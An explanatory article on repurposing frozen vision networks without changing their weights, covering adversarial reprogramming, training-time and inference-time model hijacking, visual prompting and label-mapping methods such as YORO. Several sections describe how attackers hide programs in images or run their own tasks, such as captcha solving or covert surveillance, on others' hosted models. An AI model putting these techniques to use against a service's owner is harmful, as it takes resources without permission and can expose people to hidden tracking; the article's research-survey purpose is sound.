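# Repurposing frozen vision models: input reprogramming, activation steering and model hijacking

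## What does it mean to give a frozen vision network a new task?

A trained image network can do a task its designers never planned, without any change to the network. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) of Google Brain first demonstrated this in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They took classifiers trained to name 1,000 kinds of object and made them count squares. They set a small picture of squares inside a larger learned pattern, gave the combined image to the classifier, and matched some of its existing labels to counts, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

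A network is frozen when its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Repurposing a large frozen model lets its owner get a second use out of it cheaply. It also gives other people a way to run their own tasks on a system that someone else built, pays for and is responsible for.

### The network and its parts

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network passes these numbers through a series of functions called layers. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, the whole network is

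$$f(x) = f_n(f_{n-1}(\dots f_2(f_1(x))))$$

where $x$ is the image and $n$ is the depth. The last layer, $f_n$, is the output layer, and the layers before it are hidden layers. Each one takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The numbers that a layer returns for a given image are its activations; the lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) use the word both for a single number and for the whole list. Weights are the same for every image, whereas activations differ from one image to the next.

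A classifier's output layer returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many papers call the raw scores logits. Some services return all the scores and others return only the label, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to reinterpret the output for a new task.

At each step of training, the software computes the gradient, which measures how fast and in which direction the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The software can also compute the gradient for the pixels of the input image. An ordinary optimiser can therefore learn a pattern for a frozen network by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pattern in the image to reduce the error.

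Most vision networks have two parts. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a backbone, which holds most of the parameters and turns the image into general visual features, and a much smaller head, which turns those features into answers for one task. In an object classifier, the head may be a single layer with 1,000 outputs.

Three kinds of model recur in this field. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each activation in the early layers depends on one small patch, and later layers combine patches into larger regions. The six networks that Elsayed and colleagues repurposed to count squares were all convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and lets every token draw on every other token through an operation called attention. Many vision transformers carry an additional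 token, the CLS token, whose final activation summarizes the image. Some have no CLS token, including AIMv2, one of the models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026).

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, differs from an ordinary classifier more in its training than in its layers. It has a text encoder and an image encoder, which may be a convolutional network or a transformer. Training on pairs of images and captions brings each image's vector close to its caption's vector. To classify an image, the user writes a short description of each class and picks the one whose vector is nearest to the image's. CLIP therefore has no fixed list of labels. Repurposing an ordinary classifier requires a label mapping, a rule that turns its original classes into answers for the new task. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) notes that recent methods for CLIP work on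 the match between image and text instead.

Developers usually build vision models in two stages. They first pretrain the model at length on a large, general collection of images, then fine-tune it by further training some or all of its weights on data for a particular task. Fine-tuning often works very well, but it requires access to the weights, permission to change them, and hardware powerful enough for a model of that size.

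A linear probe is the simplest way to use a pretrained network without fine-tuning it. The experimenter freezes the network, records its activations, and trains one linear layer to score each new class with a weighted sum of those activations. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), for example, the probe maps the features of a frozen backbone to 1,000 classes and is trained for ten passes through the data. A probe is much smaller than the network it is trained on. ViT-B, a modestly sized vision transformer, has 86 million parameters and 768 numbers per token, so a probe on one token with 1,000 classes has about 769,000 parameters, less than one per cent of the network. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) treats probing frozen features as the standard way to compare current vision models.

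The probe is also a useful baseline for judging repurposing methods. If it performs the new task well, the activations already contained the necessary information in an easily readable form, and a cleverer method that does worse is held back by having less access. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or in a form that one linear layer cannot extract.

### Three places to act without touching the weights

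Someone who leaves the weights alone can still act on the input, on a hidden layer or on the reading of the output. All three fit into one line:

$$\hat{y} = h\big(f_n(\dots f_{k+1}(s(f_k(\dots f_1(g(x))))))\big)$$

Here $g$ alters the image before it enters the network, $s$ alters the activations from layer $k$, and $h$ turns the output into an answer $\hat{y}$ for the new task. Every $f$ stays frozen. Most methods use only one or two of these additions.

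Input reprogramming uses $g$ and $h$. In the square-counting case, $g$ placed the small picture inside the learned pattern, which Elsayed and colleagues call a program, and $h$ was a fixed table that mapped object names to numbers. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, describe the method as this same chain of input transformation, frozen model and output mapping. Activation steering uses $s$, which may add the same offset to the activations for every image or replace them with activations recorded from earlier runs.

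The input transformation $g$ and the label mapping limit each other. If $g$ leads the classifier to answer "white shark" for both three squares and four, no table of labels can separate the two cases. Ye, Chen and Liu formalize this by splitting the error that remains even with unlimited data into the information that the original labels fail to preserve and the loss from restrictions on the mapping. A service that returns only labels can also never give more distinct answers to a single query than it has classes. Full scores avoid this limit because two images with the same top label may still have quite different scores for the other 999 classes.

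| Place of the change | What it takes to find the change | What it takes to use it on each new image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Gradients make the search efficient, which normally means having the weights; with queries alone, the search has to proceed by trial | Queries: send the altered image and read the answer |
| Hidden layer | Recorded activations, or gradients if an optimiser learns the change | Control of the running model, so as to alter activations midway |
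| Reading of the output | Labelled examples of the new task and the model's responses to them; no gradients through the model | Queries; reading a hidden layer in place of the output takes sight of the running model |

The middle and right-hand columns can differ. An attacker with a downloaded copy of a model can compute gradients on that copy and later use the finished program on a hosted version that accepts only queries. Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's parameters while learning the program, but they point out that afterwards the attacker only has to store the program, add it to the data and translate the resulting label, while the target network does nearly all of the computing.

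*Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey by Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), uses a slightly different classification. It counts the embedding, the first conversion of the input into vectors, as a separate place to intervene, alongside the raw input and the deeper hidden layers. For images, the embedding is much like an early hidden layer, because an outsider who can only submit pictures cannot change it directly. The terminology is also inconsistent, as the survey points out. "Prompt tuning" means any change to the raw input in some papers and the insertion of learned vectors in others, and "model reprogramming" is used almost as inconsistently. Input reprogramming is also called adversarial reprogramming, visual reprogramming or visual prompting, depending on whether the writer is thinking of it as an attack or a useful technique.

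"Frozen" means only that the stored weights are unchanged. The system as a whole still computes a different function, and anyone who checks only that the weight file is intact will miss the change. Elsayed and colleagues observe that their program is equivalent to a bias in the first layer, a constant added to what that layer computes. Adding a fixed offset to a hidden layer can often have the same effect as changing a bias inside the network.

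### Adding, selecting and correcting

The literature reports quite different achievements in similar language, and much confusion follows from this.

Adding a task means getting the network to do something that it was not trained to do and that none of its original outputs represents. Counting squares is a clear example for an image classifier, because none of its classes stands for a number. The person who repurposes the model therefore has to assign new meanings to its outputs.

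Selecting a task means choosing among things that the model can already do. A model trained to complete images may find the edges of objects after one kind of worked example and colour a greyscale photograph after another. If a change to its activations produces the edges without any example, the change has selected an ability the model already had. Ye, Cai and colleagues suggest in their survey that large models may learn many sub-functions, or "circuits", and that a prompt may activate the one a task needs. They base this largely on experience with prompting and say that a complete theory is still an open problem.

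Correcting a network changes how it reaches some of its answers but keeps the task and the meaning of the labels the same. Suppose a classifier tends to label any animal on sand a camel. An engineer could improve its performance on the original task by weakening the influence of sand on a hidden layer, so that it labels a cow on a beach as a cow. Someone could also strengthen that influence to make the mistake more frequent.

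In practice, a user is selecting a task if the model as delivered can already perform it through its ordinary inputs and outputs, and adding one if it cannot. Writing new class names for CLIP is selecting, because CLIP is designed to compare images with arbitrary descriptions. An added task may rely on information the network already contains. For example, a model trained only to recognise emotions may retain traces of a person's identity, because its training gave it no reason to discard them. Using that model to identify people still counts as adding a task.

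The distinction matters because each claim needs different evidence. Anyone claiming to have added a task should report accuracy on unseen examples of it, compared with chance and preferably with a linear probe. For selection, the natural comparison is the same model given the same task in the ordinary way. A correction has to reduce the targeted errors and leave the model's other answers mostly unchanged, so a high score on a new task would not be evidence of a correction.

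### Two senses of "model hijacking"

Security researchers use the term "model hijacking" for two attacks that make another party's model perform an unintended task. The attacks have little in common technically.

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the term "model hijacking" for an attack on training. The attacker slips disguised examples of their own task into the training data, and the owner unknowingly trains a model that performs both tasks. Hijacking adds a whole classification task, whereas ordinary data poisoning aims to make a model less accurate, and a backdoor usually forces one particular answer when a small trigger appears in the image. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) still use the term this way in *Osmosis Distillation*, where they plant the second task in compact synthetic datasets that others download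 for fine-tuning.

*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for an attack on a trained model. The attacker has no influence on training and changes neither the weights nor the image. Instead, the attacker compares the model's scores or hidden features for a new image with those for a few labelled examples, and gives the image the label of the closest example.

Only this later, inference-time sense of hijacking describes a frozen network. In training-time hijacking, the owner's own training run writes the attacker's task into the weights, so carefully vetting the training data is a possible defence. Vetting does not help much against inference-time hijacking, because the model may come from clean data and a trusted supplier. The method of Salem and colleagues cannot handle more classes than the original task has, but that of Ghorbel and colleagues has no such limit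 because it compares whole lists of numbers. Square counting is also an inference-time attack when an outsider does it against the owner's wishes, although its inventors used another name.

Geng and colleagues use "repurposing" in an unusual sense. In their cross-task repurposing attack, someone steals a model, replaces its head and fine-tunes the result, so the weights do not stay frozen.

### Who repurposes a model

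The owner has the most options, with access to the weights, the gradients and the running model. Owners still have reasons not to change the weights. Ye, Cai and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes computing power, special hardware and energy. They argue that the number of values to learn in reprogramming depends mainly on the size of the task's inputs and outputs, and hardly on the size of the model. An owner can also misuse the model. Ghorbel and colleagues imagine a company or public authority that buys an emotion-recognition model for its cameras from a reputable vendor, then secretly uses it on the same video to track minorities. Inspecting the model would not reveal this, because it would be identical to the one the vendor delivered.

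A paying customer can normally only query the model. The customer may want to sort medical scans with an object recognition service, and may have too few scans to train a model from scratch. The same technique can be a legitimate way to save resources or an abuse of the service, depending on the contract and the task.

An attacker may only be able to query the model, or may have its weights because the developer published them. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a cloud photo service whose classifier is used to solve captchas, the picture puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, for someone opening spam accounts. Salem and colleagues add that the attacker saves on hosting. They put the saving at between 11 cents and 2.44 dollars an hour on Google's European servers at the time, or only about 80 to 1,750 dollars a month. A more serious motive they give is that the owner may be held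 responsible if a hijacked model provides an illegal service.

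## How can a pattern added to the image make a classifier do a new task?

Elsayed and colleagues trained the pixel values of their program instead of the classifier's weights. They used six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Learning the program and using it

The new task comes with small pictures and a right answer for each. Let $\tilde{X}$ be one of these pictures, placed at the centre of an otherwise empty canvas as large as the images the network normally takes. The program is

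$$P = \tanh(W \odot M)$$

Here $W$ is an array of trainable numbers, one for each colour value on the canvas. $M$ is a mask with zeros over the central area and ones everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of the rescaled photographs that these classifiers take. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the program is blank where the small picture sits. The image that goes into the network is the sum of the two:

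$$X_{adv} = \tilde{X} + P$$

Elsayed and colleagues included the mask to make the program easier to see, but the method also works without it.

They wrote down the label mapping before training and never adjusted it. Let $m(\tilde{y})$ be the ImageNet label that stands for the answer $\tilde{y}$ (the table may also assign several labels to one answer). The optimiser then looks for

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \big( -\log \Pr(m(\tilde{y}) \mid X_{adv}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 \big)$$

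over the training pictures. The first term is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the label that stands for the right answer. At a probability of 1 per cent the term is about 4.6, and at 99 per cent it is about 0.01. The probabilities of all 1,000 classes add up to one, so reducing this term also pushes down every label that has no part in the new task. The second term penalises large values in $W$, which reduces overfitting.

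All this happens once for each combination of network and task. To classify a new picture, the user only has to place it in the centre of the canvas, add the same $P$, run the network and look up the label in the table. The user doesn't need to know the right answer for any of these steps.

### The counting example in numbers

Each counting picture measures 36 by 36 pixels and contains between one and ten white squares with black frames. Each square is nine pixels wide, and the picture has room for 16. The picture sits at the centre of a 299 by 299 pixel image, where it takes up less than 1.5 per cent of the area, and the program forms a wide border around it. With three colour values per pixel, the full image has 268,203 values. The picture uses 3,888 of them, which leaves 264,315 trainable values for the program.

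The table assigns the first ten ImageNet labels, in order, to the counts one to ten, so "white shark", the third label, means three squares and "ostrich", the tenth, means ten. A working frame must make the classifier give its highest score to the third label whenever the centre holds three squares, wherever they are, and to the fourth label when it holds four.

For Inception V3, one of the six networks, the researchers trained the frame for 100,000 steps of 200 pictures each, or 20 million pictures in all. They then tested the reprogrammed network on 100,000 randomly drawn pictures, and it gave the true count 99.93 per cent of the time.

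There are only 58,650 ways to place one to ten identical squares in 16 positions, so almost every test picture must already have occurred during training. The result shows that the right frame can make a fixed object classifier separate ten counts almost perfectly, but it is weak evidence of how well a program handles pictures that are new to it. The other two tasks are better evidence of that.

### Results in 2018

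Elsayed and colleagues repeated the procedure with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. Both include separate test pictures that are not used for training. All three new tasks have ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Network | Original task, ImageNet (%) | Counting squares (%) | MNIST, test (%) | CIFAR-10, test (%) |
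|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained | 77.6 | not reported | 97.52 | not reported |

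On MNIST the programs worked almost as well on new digits as on the training digits (97.5 against 97.8 per cent for Inception V3), so they had not simply memorised examples. CIFAR-10 was much harder, with accuracy about that of a typical fully connected network, which lacks the convolutional filters that suit images. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether a frame of pixels is too limited for this task or whether a good frame exists that the optimiser failed to find.

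The last row of the table covers a defence called adversarial training, in which developers mix deliberately misleading images into every training batch so that the network learns to classify them correctly. This is one of the most common protections against manipulated inputs, but it made almost no difference here. According to Elsayed and colleagues, this is likely because the user of a program wants the network to perform a new function rather than make a particular mistake, and because a program can be far larger than the faint changes that adversarial training prepares a network for.

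They also tested whether the method depends on the new pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Handwritten digits have edges and curves, as photographs do, so the network might just be reusing its edge detectors. To check, they scrambled the digits' pixels until they no longer looked like images. The programs still worked, with accuracy close to that on ordinary digits and sometimes higher, so visual similarity between the two tasks cannot fully explain why the method works.

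Training seemed to matter in the 2018 experiments. When the researchers tried to learn MNIST programs for the same six architectures with random weights, only one came close to its trained accuracy, and the rest did much worse. They suspected that the cause might be mundane, such as badly scaled random weights. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, later gave good grounds for that suspicion. Their untrained networks, also of six architectures, classified MNIST digits with accuracies not far below the 2018 figures for trained networks, provided that the batch normalisation layers (which rescale activations) had suitable starting values. Their best results came from enlarging the digit to the full canvas and blending it with the program, so the comparison with 2018 is not exact. Still, the poor 2018 results for untrained networks no longer support the claim that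 reprogramming needs a trained network.

A frame that fills nearly the whole image is easy to notice, and Elsayed and colleagues tested how well they could hide it, using Inception V3 and the digit task throughout. A much smaller frame still worked, with lower accuracy, and so did a program so faint that a person could hardly see it. In the most elaborate version, they scrambled the digit's pixels in a fixed order, reduced both digit and program to a small fraction of the normal pixel range, and added them to an ordinary photograph, the same one for every digit. The result looked like a normal ImageNet picture, yet the model's label still identified the hidden digit, though again with lower accuracy.

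### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

Elsayed and colleagues show with a short argument that the method cannot work on every kind of model. Suppose that the model is linear, which means that its score is a weighted sum of its inputs. The input consists of the picture $\tilde{x}$ and the program $\theta$, with weights $v_{\tilde{x}}$ for the first and $v_\theta$ for the second. The score is then

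$$v^\top x = v_{\tilde{x}}^\top \tilde{x} + v_\theta^\top \theta$$

Now compare two pictures, $\tilde{x}_1$ and $\tilde{x}_2$, inside the same program:

$$v^\top x_1 - v^\top x_2 = v_{\tilde{x}}^\top (\tilde{x}_1 - \tilde{x}_2)$$

In a linear model with a single score, the program adds the same amount to the score of every picture. This can shift the model towards one answer for all of them, but it cannot change how much weight any part of the picture receives. If the model's original weights do not distinguish three squares from four, no program will make them do so. The same holds for a linear model with one score per class, because the program adds a constant to each class's score.

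This limit does not apply to a network with nonlinear layers. Many hidden units compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. If the frame around the picture contributes a large negative amount to that sum, the unit outputs zero whatever the picture contains. If it contributes a positive amount, differences between pictures can affect the unit's output. A fixed frame can therefore switch units on and off, which changes the weights that effectively apply to the picture. In a convolutional network, most of this has to happen in the deeper layers, because the small early filters mostly cover either the frame or the picture, and only deeper units respond to regions large enough to include both.

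In a convolutional network, adding a pattern to the image is only loosely equivalent to changing the first layer's biases. The layer normally uses one bias per filter for the whole image, but the pattern can differ from pixel to pixel, so it acts as a separate bias at each position. The pattern therefore has many more adjustable values than the layer has biases.

Nonlinearity is necessary for reprogramming, but the argument does not show that it is enough. The untrained networks tested in 2018 were also nonlinear, and most were hard to reprogram. A separate literature studies the harder question of what else a network needs.

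### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

The method's original name, adversarial reprogramming, groups it with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model err. For example, adding a faint pattern to an image of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. The attacker usually computes the pattern for one particular image. The goal may be any wrong answer or a specific one chosen beforehand.

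A program must do something more complicated than an adversarial example, because it has to make the output vary correctly with the picture in the centre, for pictures that nobody has labelled. An attacker can build effective adversarial examples by treating a deep network as approximately linear, since the attack only needs to push a score up or down, but a program depends on the nonlinear behaviour that this approximation leaves out.

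Universal perturbations are closer relatives. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that changes the label of most natural images:

$$\hat{k}(x + v) \neq \hat{k}(x) \ \text{ for most } x, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p \leq \xi$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label of image $x$ and $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a label, it computes the smallest extra push that would, adds this to the pattern and shrinks the total back within the limit. With changes of at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 for each colour value, one pattern changed the labels of between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of 50,000 validation images, depending on the network.

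Both methods compute one pattern in advance and add it to every input, but they have different goals. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that one network gave most of the mislabelled images one of a few dominant labels. That is fine for an attacker who only wants errors, but a program with this effect would be useless because it has to keep ten answers distinct.

An adversarial program can also be more conspicuous than a universal perturbation, which is meant to go unnoticed on other people's images. People who reprogram a classifier normally submit their own images and don't need to hide the program, so Elsayed and colleagues limited its visibility only when testing concealment.

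### Parasitic computing and weird machines

This behaviour resembles two older ideas in computer security. One is parasitic computing, which Albert-László Barabási and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame proposed in 2001. They split a hard logic problem into many small parts and encoded each part in a message to another computer on the internet. When the receiving computer ran the check it runs on every message, it also computed the answer to that part. The sender used other people's computers without permission but did not break into them.

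A weird machine is a system that can perform computations outside its specification when given specially constructed input. According to a guest post by Alex Shepherd on the security blog *Light Blue Touchpaper*, Elsayed and colleagues saw a similarity between their method and weird machines but preferred to classify it as parasitic computing. That term emphasizes whose resources are used rather than the system's unplanned abilities, which fits their examples, where the attacker mainly gains free computation.

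The comparison with weird machines leads Elsayed and colleagues to a conjecture about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. With suitable memory, such a network can in principle perform any computation. They suggest that an attacker might then only need inputs that trigger a few elementary operations, such as raising a counter, lowering it, and moving to another place in the input when the counter reaches zero. By chaining these operations, the attacker could run an arbitrary program. They say this could turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots. Their experiments support a much narrower conclusion, because an image classifier makes one pass through a fixed series of layers, and each program they learned gave it one fixed new function with ten possible answers.

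### From attack to visual prompting

The same procedure also has non-hostile uses. As Shepherd recounts, Tsai, Chen and Ho adapted ImageNet classifiers to medical images in 2020 with access only to the models' outputs. The wider change came with *Visual Prompting* by Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022). Users of language models had learned to get new behaviour by adding text to the input without changing the weights, and the team asked whether added pixels could do the same for vision models. In the abstract under the paper's other title, *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, they name adversarial reprogramming as one of the two approaches they follow.

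They wanted to know how well a pattern in the image could replace fine-tuning or a linear probe when adapting a pretrained model to an ordinary task. They also saw an advantage in changing only the input, because users can do this even when someone else owns the system's weights. For example, they imagined a pedestrian wearing a printed pattern that makes cars' vision systems more likely to detect the wearer. They did not test anything of that kind, and they learned all their prompts with gradients through the model, so a user can do without access to the weights only after the prompt has been learned.

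Elsayed and colleagues put a tiny picture inside a large frame. Bahng and colleagues instead enlarged each picture to the network's full input size of 224 by 224 pixels and added a pattern to its outer 30 pixels on every side, which left most of the picture unchanged. This border has 69,840 trainable values, about a quarter as many as the counting program. The team chose this design after trying patches of various sizes and positions on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, where even a one-pixel patch raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

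The more important change was in how they read the output. CLIP needs no table matching old labels to new ones, so they used descriptions such as "This is a photo of a [label]" and trained the border to move each picture's vector towards that of the correct description. For three ordinary classifiers, they kept the 2018 approach of assigning new classes to old ones arbitrarily, but left the unused labels out of the loss.

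They tested each model on 12 datasets, and the table gives the average accuracy. "Before adaptation" means that CLIP used only text descriptions and the other models used an arbitrary label table.

| Frozen model | Before adaptation (%) | Visual prompt (%) | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning, weights changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.2 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| ResNeXt, pretrained on Instagram photos | 4.4 | 32.4 | 71.7 | 83.2 |
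| Big Transfer (BiT-M) | 4.8 | 32.6 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 25.7 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

Bahng and colleagues describe visual prompting as on par with linear probing. For CLIP that is a fair if generous summary, since the prompt's average accuracy is within five points of the probe's and the prompt beats the probe on three datasets. In one of these, the model counts the three to ten objects in a computer-generated scene. Accuracy was 20.2 per cent with text descriptions alone, 81.4 per cent with the prompt added, and 66.0 per cent with a linear probe. For the other three models, the probe was more than twice as accurate as the prompt, so the claim does not hold for ordinary classifiers in general.

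With CLIP, the descriptions already select the task, and the border mostly improves accuracy. Ordinary classifiers need the pattern and the label table together to define the task, as in the 2018 work.

A small experiment suggests that the arbitrary label table accounts for part of the gap. Bahng and colleagues trained a prompt for ResNet-50 twice to classify pictures of cats and dogs. When the new class "dog" used the old label "chihuahua" and "cat" used a cat label, accuracy was 100 per cent. When they swapped the two labels, it fell to 62.5 per cent. This is a toy problem with only two classes, but it indicates that a border of pixels can't easily make up for a label table that conflicts with what the network has learned.

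Researchers have since replaced the arbitrary table with better label mappings. *You Only Reprogram Once* reports that a frozen ResNet-18 reaches 63.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a random table like the one used in 2018, and 86.2 per cent with a mapping computed from all 1,000 class scores.

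## How much access and training does this take?

Elsayed and colleagues used 20 million training pictures and full access to the weights to train their square-counting program. Someone who wants to sort a few hundred medical scans with a hosted model usually has neither. Researchers have since reduced the training needed, mainly through better label mappings. They have also reduced the access needed by estimating gradients from the model's outputs or moving most of the work to a local model.

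### From an arbitrary label table to a weighted one

With an arbitrary label table, the program has to make the network give labels unrelated to the new pictures. Looking first at how the network already responds to them is easier. Suppose a frozen ImageNet classifier receives 100 satellite pictures each of lakes, rivers and motorways, and its top label is always one of four. The invented counts below show how often each label comes up.

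| New class | "lakeside" | "seashore" | "viaduct" | "maze" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| River | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Motorway | 5 | 0 | 45 | 50 |

If a random mapping made "maze" stand for lakes, the program would have to change the label of 95 out of 100 lake pictures. Frequency mapping uses the counts to assign labels instead. *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020) found it more accurate than random assignment. A simple version starts with the largest count. Lake gets "lakeside", motorway gets "maze", and river gets "viaduct" because "lakeside" is already taken. With this mapping, the model's top label is right for 140 of the 300 pictures before any program is trained.

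This table still wastes information. It leaves out "seashore" and maps "viaduct" to river, although the model gives that label to more motorways than rivers. Tsai and colleagues improved accuracy further by assigning several original labels to each new class and averaging their scores. In their example, the average score for three fish (tench, goldfish and hammerhead) is used as the score for a diagnosis of autism. In the satellite example, "lakeside" and "seashore" could both stand for lake.

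The counts also go out of date, because training the program changes the network's responses. Iterative label mapping, which Aochuan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore recomputes the one-to-one table during training. If a half-trained program makes the network label most rivers "seashore", the updated table assigns that label to river.

Probabilistic mapping, introduced by Chengyi Cai and colleagues in 2024, keeps the whole table and turns the counts into weights. In a simplified version, 60 of the 115 pictures labelled "lakeside" are lakes, 50 are rivers and 5 are motorways, so "lakeside" counts 0.52 towards lake, 0.43 towards river and 0.04 towards motorway. The weights for "viaduct" are 0.06, 0.38 and 0.56. If a new picture scores 0.5 for each label, multiplying the scores by the weights and adding the results gives 0.29 for lake, 0.40 for river and 0.30 for motorway. The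 answer is river, even though neither label gives river its largest weight. A variant called BLM+ also uses the scores of the runner-up labels to fill in the table.

All these mappings come from counting. A user with access to gradients can instead learn a weight for every pair of original and new classes, together with the program. *You Only Reprogram Once* collects results for a frozen ResNet-18 on 12 datasets, each with a program trained for 200 passes through the data. Average accuracy was 27.2 per cent with a random table, 37.2 with frequency mapping, 40.6 with iterative mapping, 45.3 with probabilistic mapping, 46.7 with BLM+ and 56.3 with learned weights. Replacing the random table with learned weights doubled the accuracy with the same network and type of program.

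### Fitting the mapping in one pass

The method in *You Only Reprogram Once*, YORO for short, dates from September 2026 and leaves out the training of the program altogether. It runs each labelled picture through the frozen network once and uses the full list of scores, $z$, which has 1,000 entries for an ImageNet classifier. It assumes that the score lists for each new class $c$ form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around a mean $\mu_c$. All the clouds share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the scores vary together within a class. If $\pi_c$ is the share of training pictures in class $c$, the most probable class for a new picture is the one with the highest value of

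$$\log \pi_c - \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying this out produces a term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ that is the same for every class and can be dropped. What remains is

$$g_c(z) = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

This is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, so it is another table of label weights. Statisticians call the rule linear discriminant analysis and have used it since the 1930s. With one score and two equally common classes whose means are 2 and 6, it puts the boundary at 4. With 1,000 scores, the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to scores that vary a lot within a class. It also avoids counting the same evidence twice when scores rise and fall together, as those for similar dog breeds might.

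The means and the covariance depend only on running totals, so the method never has to return to a picture. The difficulty is that a covariance matrix for 1,000 scores has about half a million distinct entries, and a small training set gives a poor estimate of them. YORO therefore mixes the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a much simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{k}\, I$$

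Here $k$ is the number of scores, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/k$ is the average variance of a score. The user tries six values of $\rho$ and keeps the one that works best on held-out pictures. In tests on CLIP with 16 training pictures per class, this correction raised average accuracy from 72.7 to 77.2 per cent.

On a flower dataset with one CLIP model, YORO took 17 seconds to fit and reached 94.0 per cent accuracy. Six methods that train a program took between 45 minutes and almost two hours on the same hardware, and the most accurate of them reached 91.8 per cent.

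Much of YORO's lead over a random table on CIFAR-10 (86.2 against 63.0 per cent) comes from picture size, because YORO enlarged the pictures first and the older method did not. At the original size, YORO gets only 60.7 per cent. Across all 12 datasets at original size, it averages 54.7 per cent, better than BLM+ (46.7) but slightly worse than a trained program with learned weights (56.3). On a larger network, ResNeXt-101, it trails learned weights by 4.5 points. When every method receives enlarged pictures, however, YORO beats learned weights on ResNet-18 by more than eight points.

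An extended version of YORO trains the learned pattern, or program, for 20 passes after fitting the mapping, and keeps the result only if accuracy on held-out pictures improves. With enlarged pictures and ResNet-18, this adds 2.8 points on average, almost entirely from two datasets. Accuracy rises from 60.6 to 84.7 per cent on photographed house numbers and from 75.9 to 84.5 per cent on traffic signs, while nine of the other ten datasets do not change. On the house numbers, training the program with the mapping fixed already gives 83.4 per cent, so the program accounts for most of that gain. A good mapping from the network's scores seems to make the program nearly redundant for tasks that resemble the network's original one, but the program still matters for digits and signs, which are further from ImageNet's categories.

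YORO is also close to a linear probe. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 raw scores as weighted sums of 512 hidden activations, so a linear rule on the scores can normally reproduce any linear rule on those activations. Access to the full scores can therefore be almost as useful as access to the last hidden layer. YORO's results are better evidence of how much the network already computes than of what a pattern in the image can do.

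### Text labels in CLIP

CLIP's users describe the new classes in words, but they still have to combine several descriptions of a class into one score, usually the average or maximum of the descriptions' similarities to the image.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, argue that one program can't serve all these descriptions well. They trained one on flower pictures and looked at its effect on two similar plants, the artichoke and the globe thistle. For an artichoke picture, the program increased the picture's similarity to a description of the petals' colour but reduced its similarity to one of the stem and leaves. It also favoured descriptions of shape, which match the pictures closely but don't help tell the plants apart, since both have large, round, spiky flowers.

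Their solution is to divide the descriptions into groups and train a separate program for each. A language model can name the aspects that matter and write descriptions for each one, or a clustering algorithm can group existing descriptions by their vectors. The weight of description $a_p$ in the score of class $y_q$ is then

$$\omega_{p,q} = \frac{N(a_p, y_q)}{\sum_{a'} N(a', y_q)}$$

where the sum covers the descriptions of that class, and $N$ counts how often a description is among the $k$ closest matches for the class's training pictures. If an artichoke's stem description appears 12 times and its shape description 4 times, and it has no others, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

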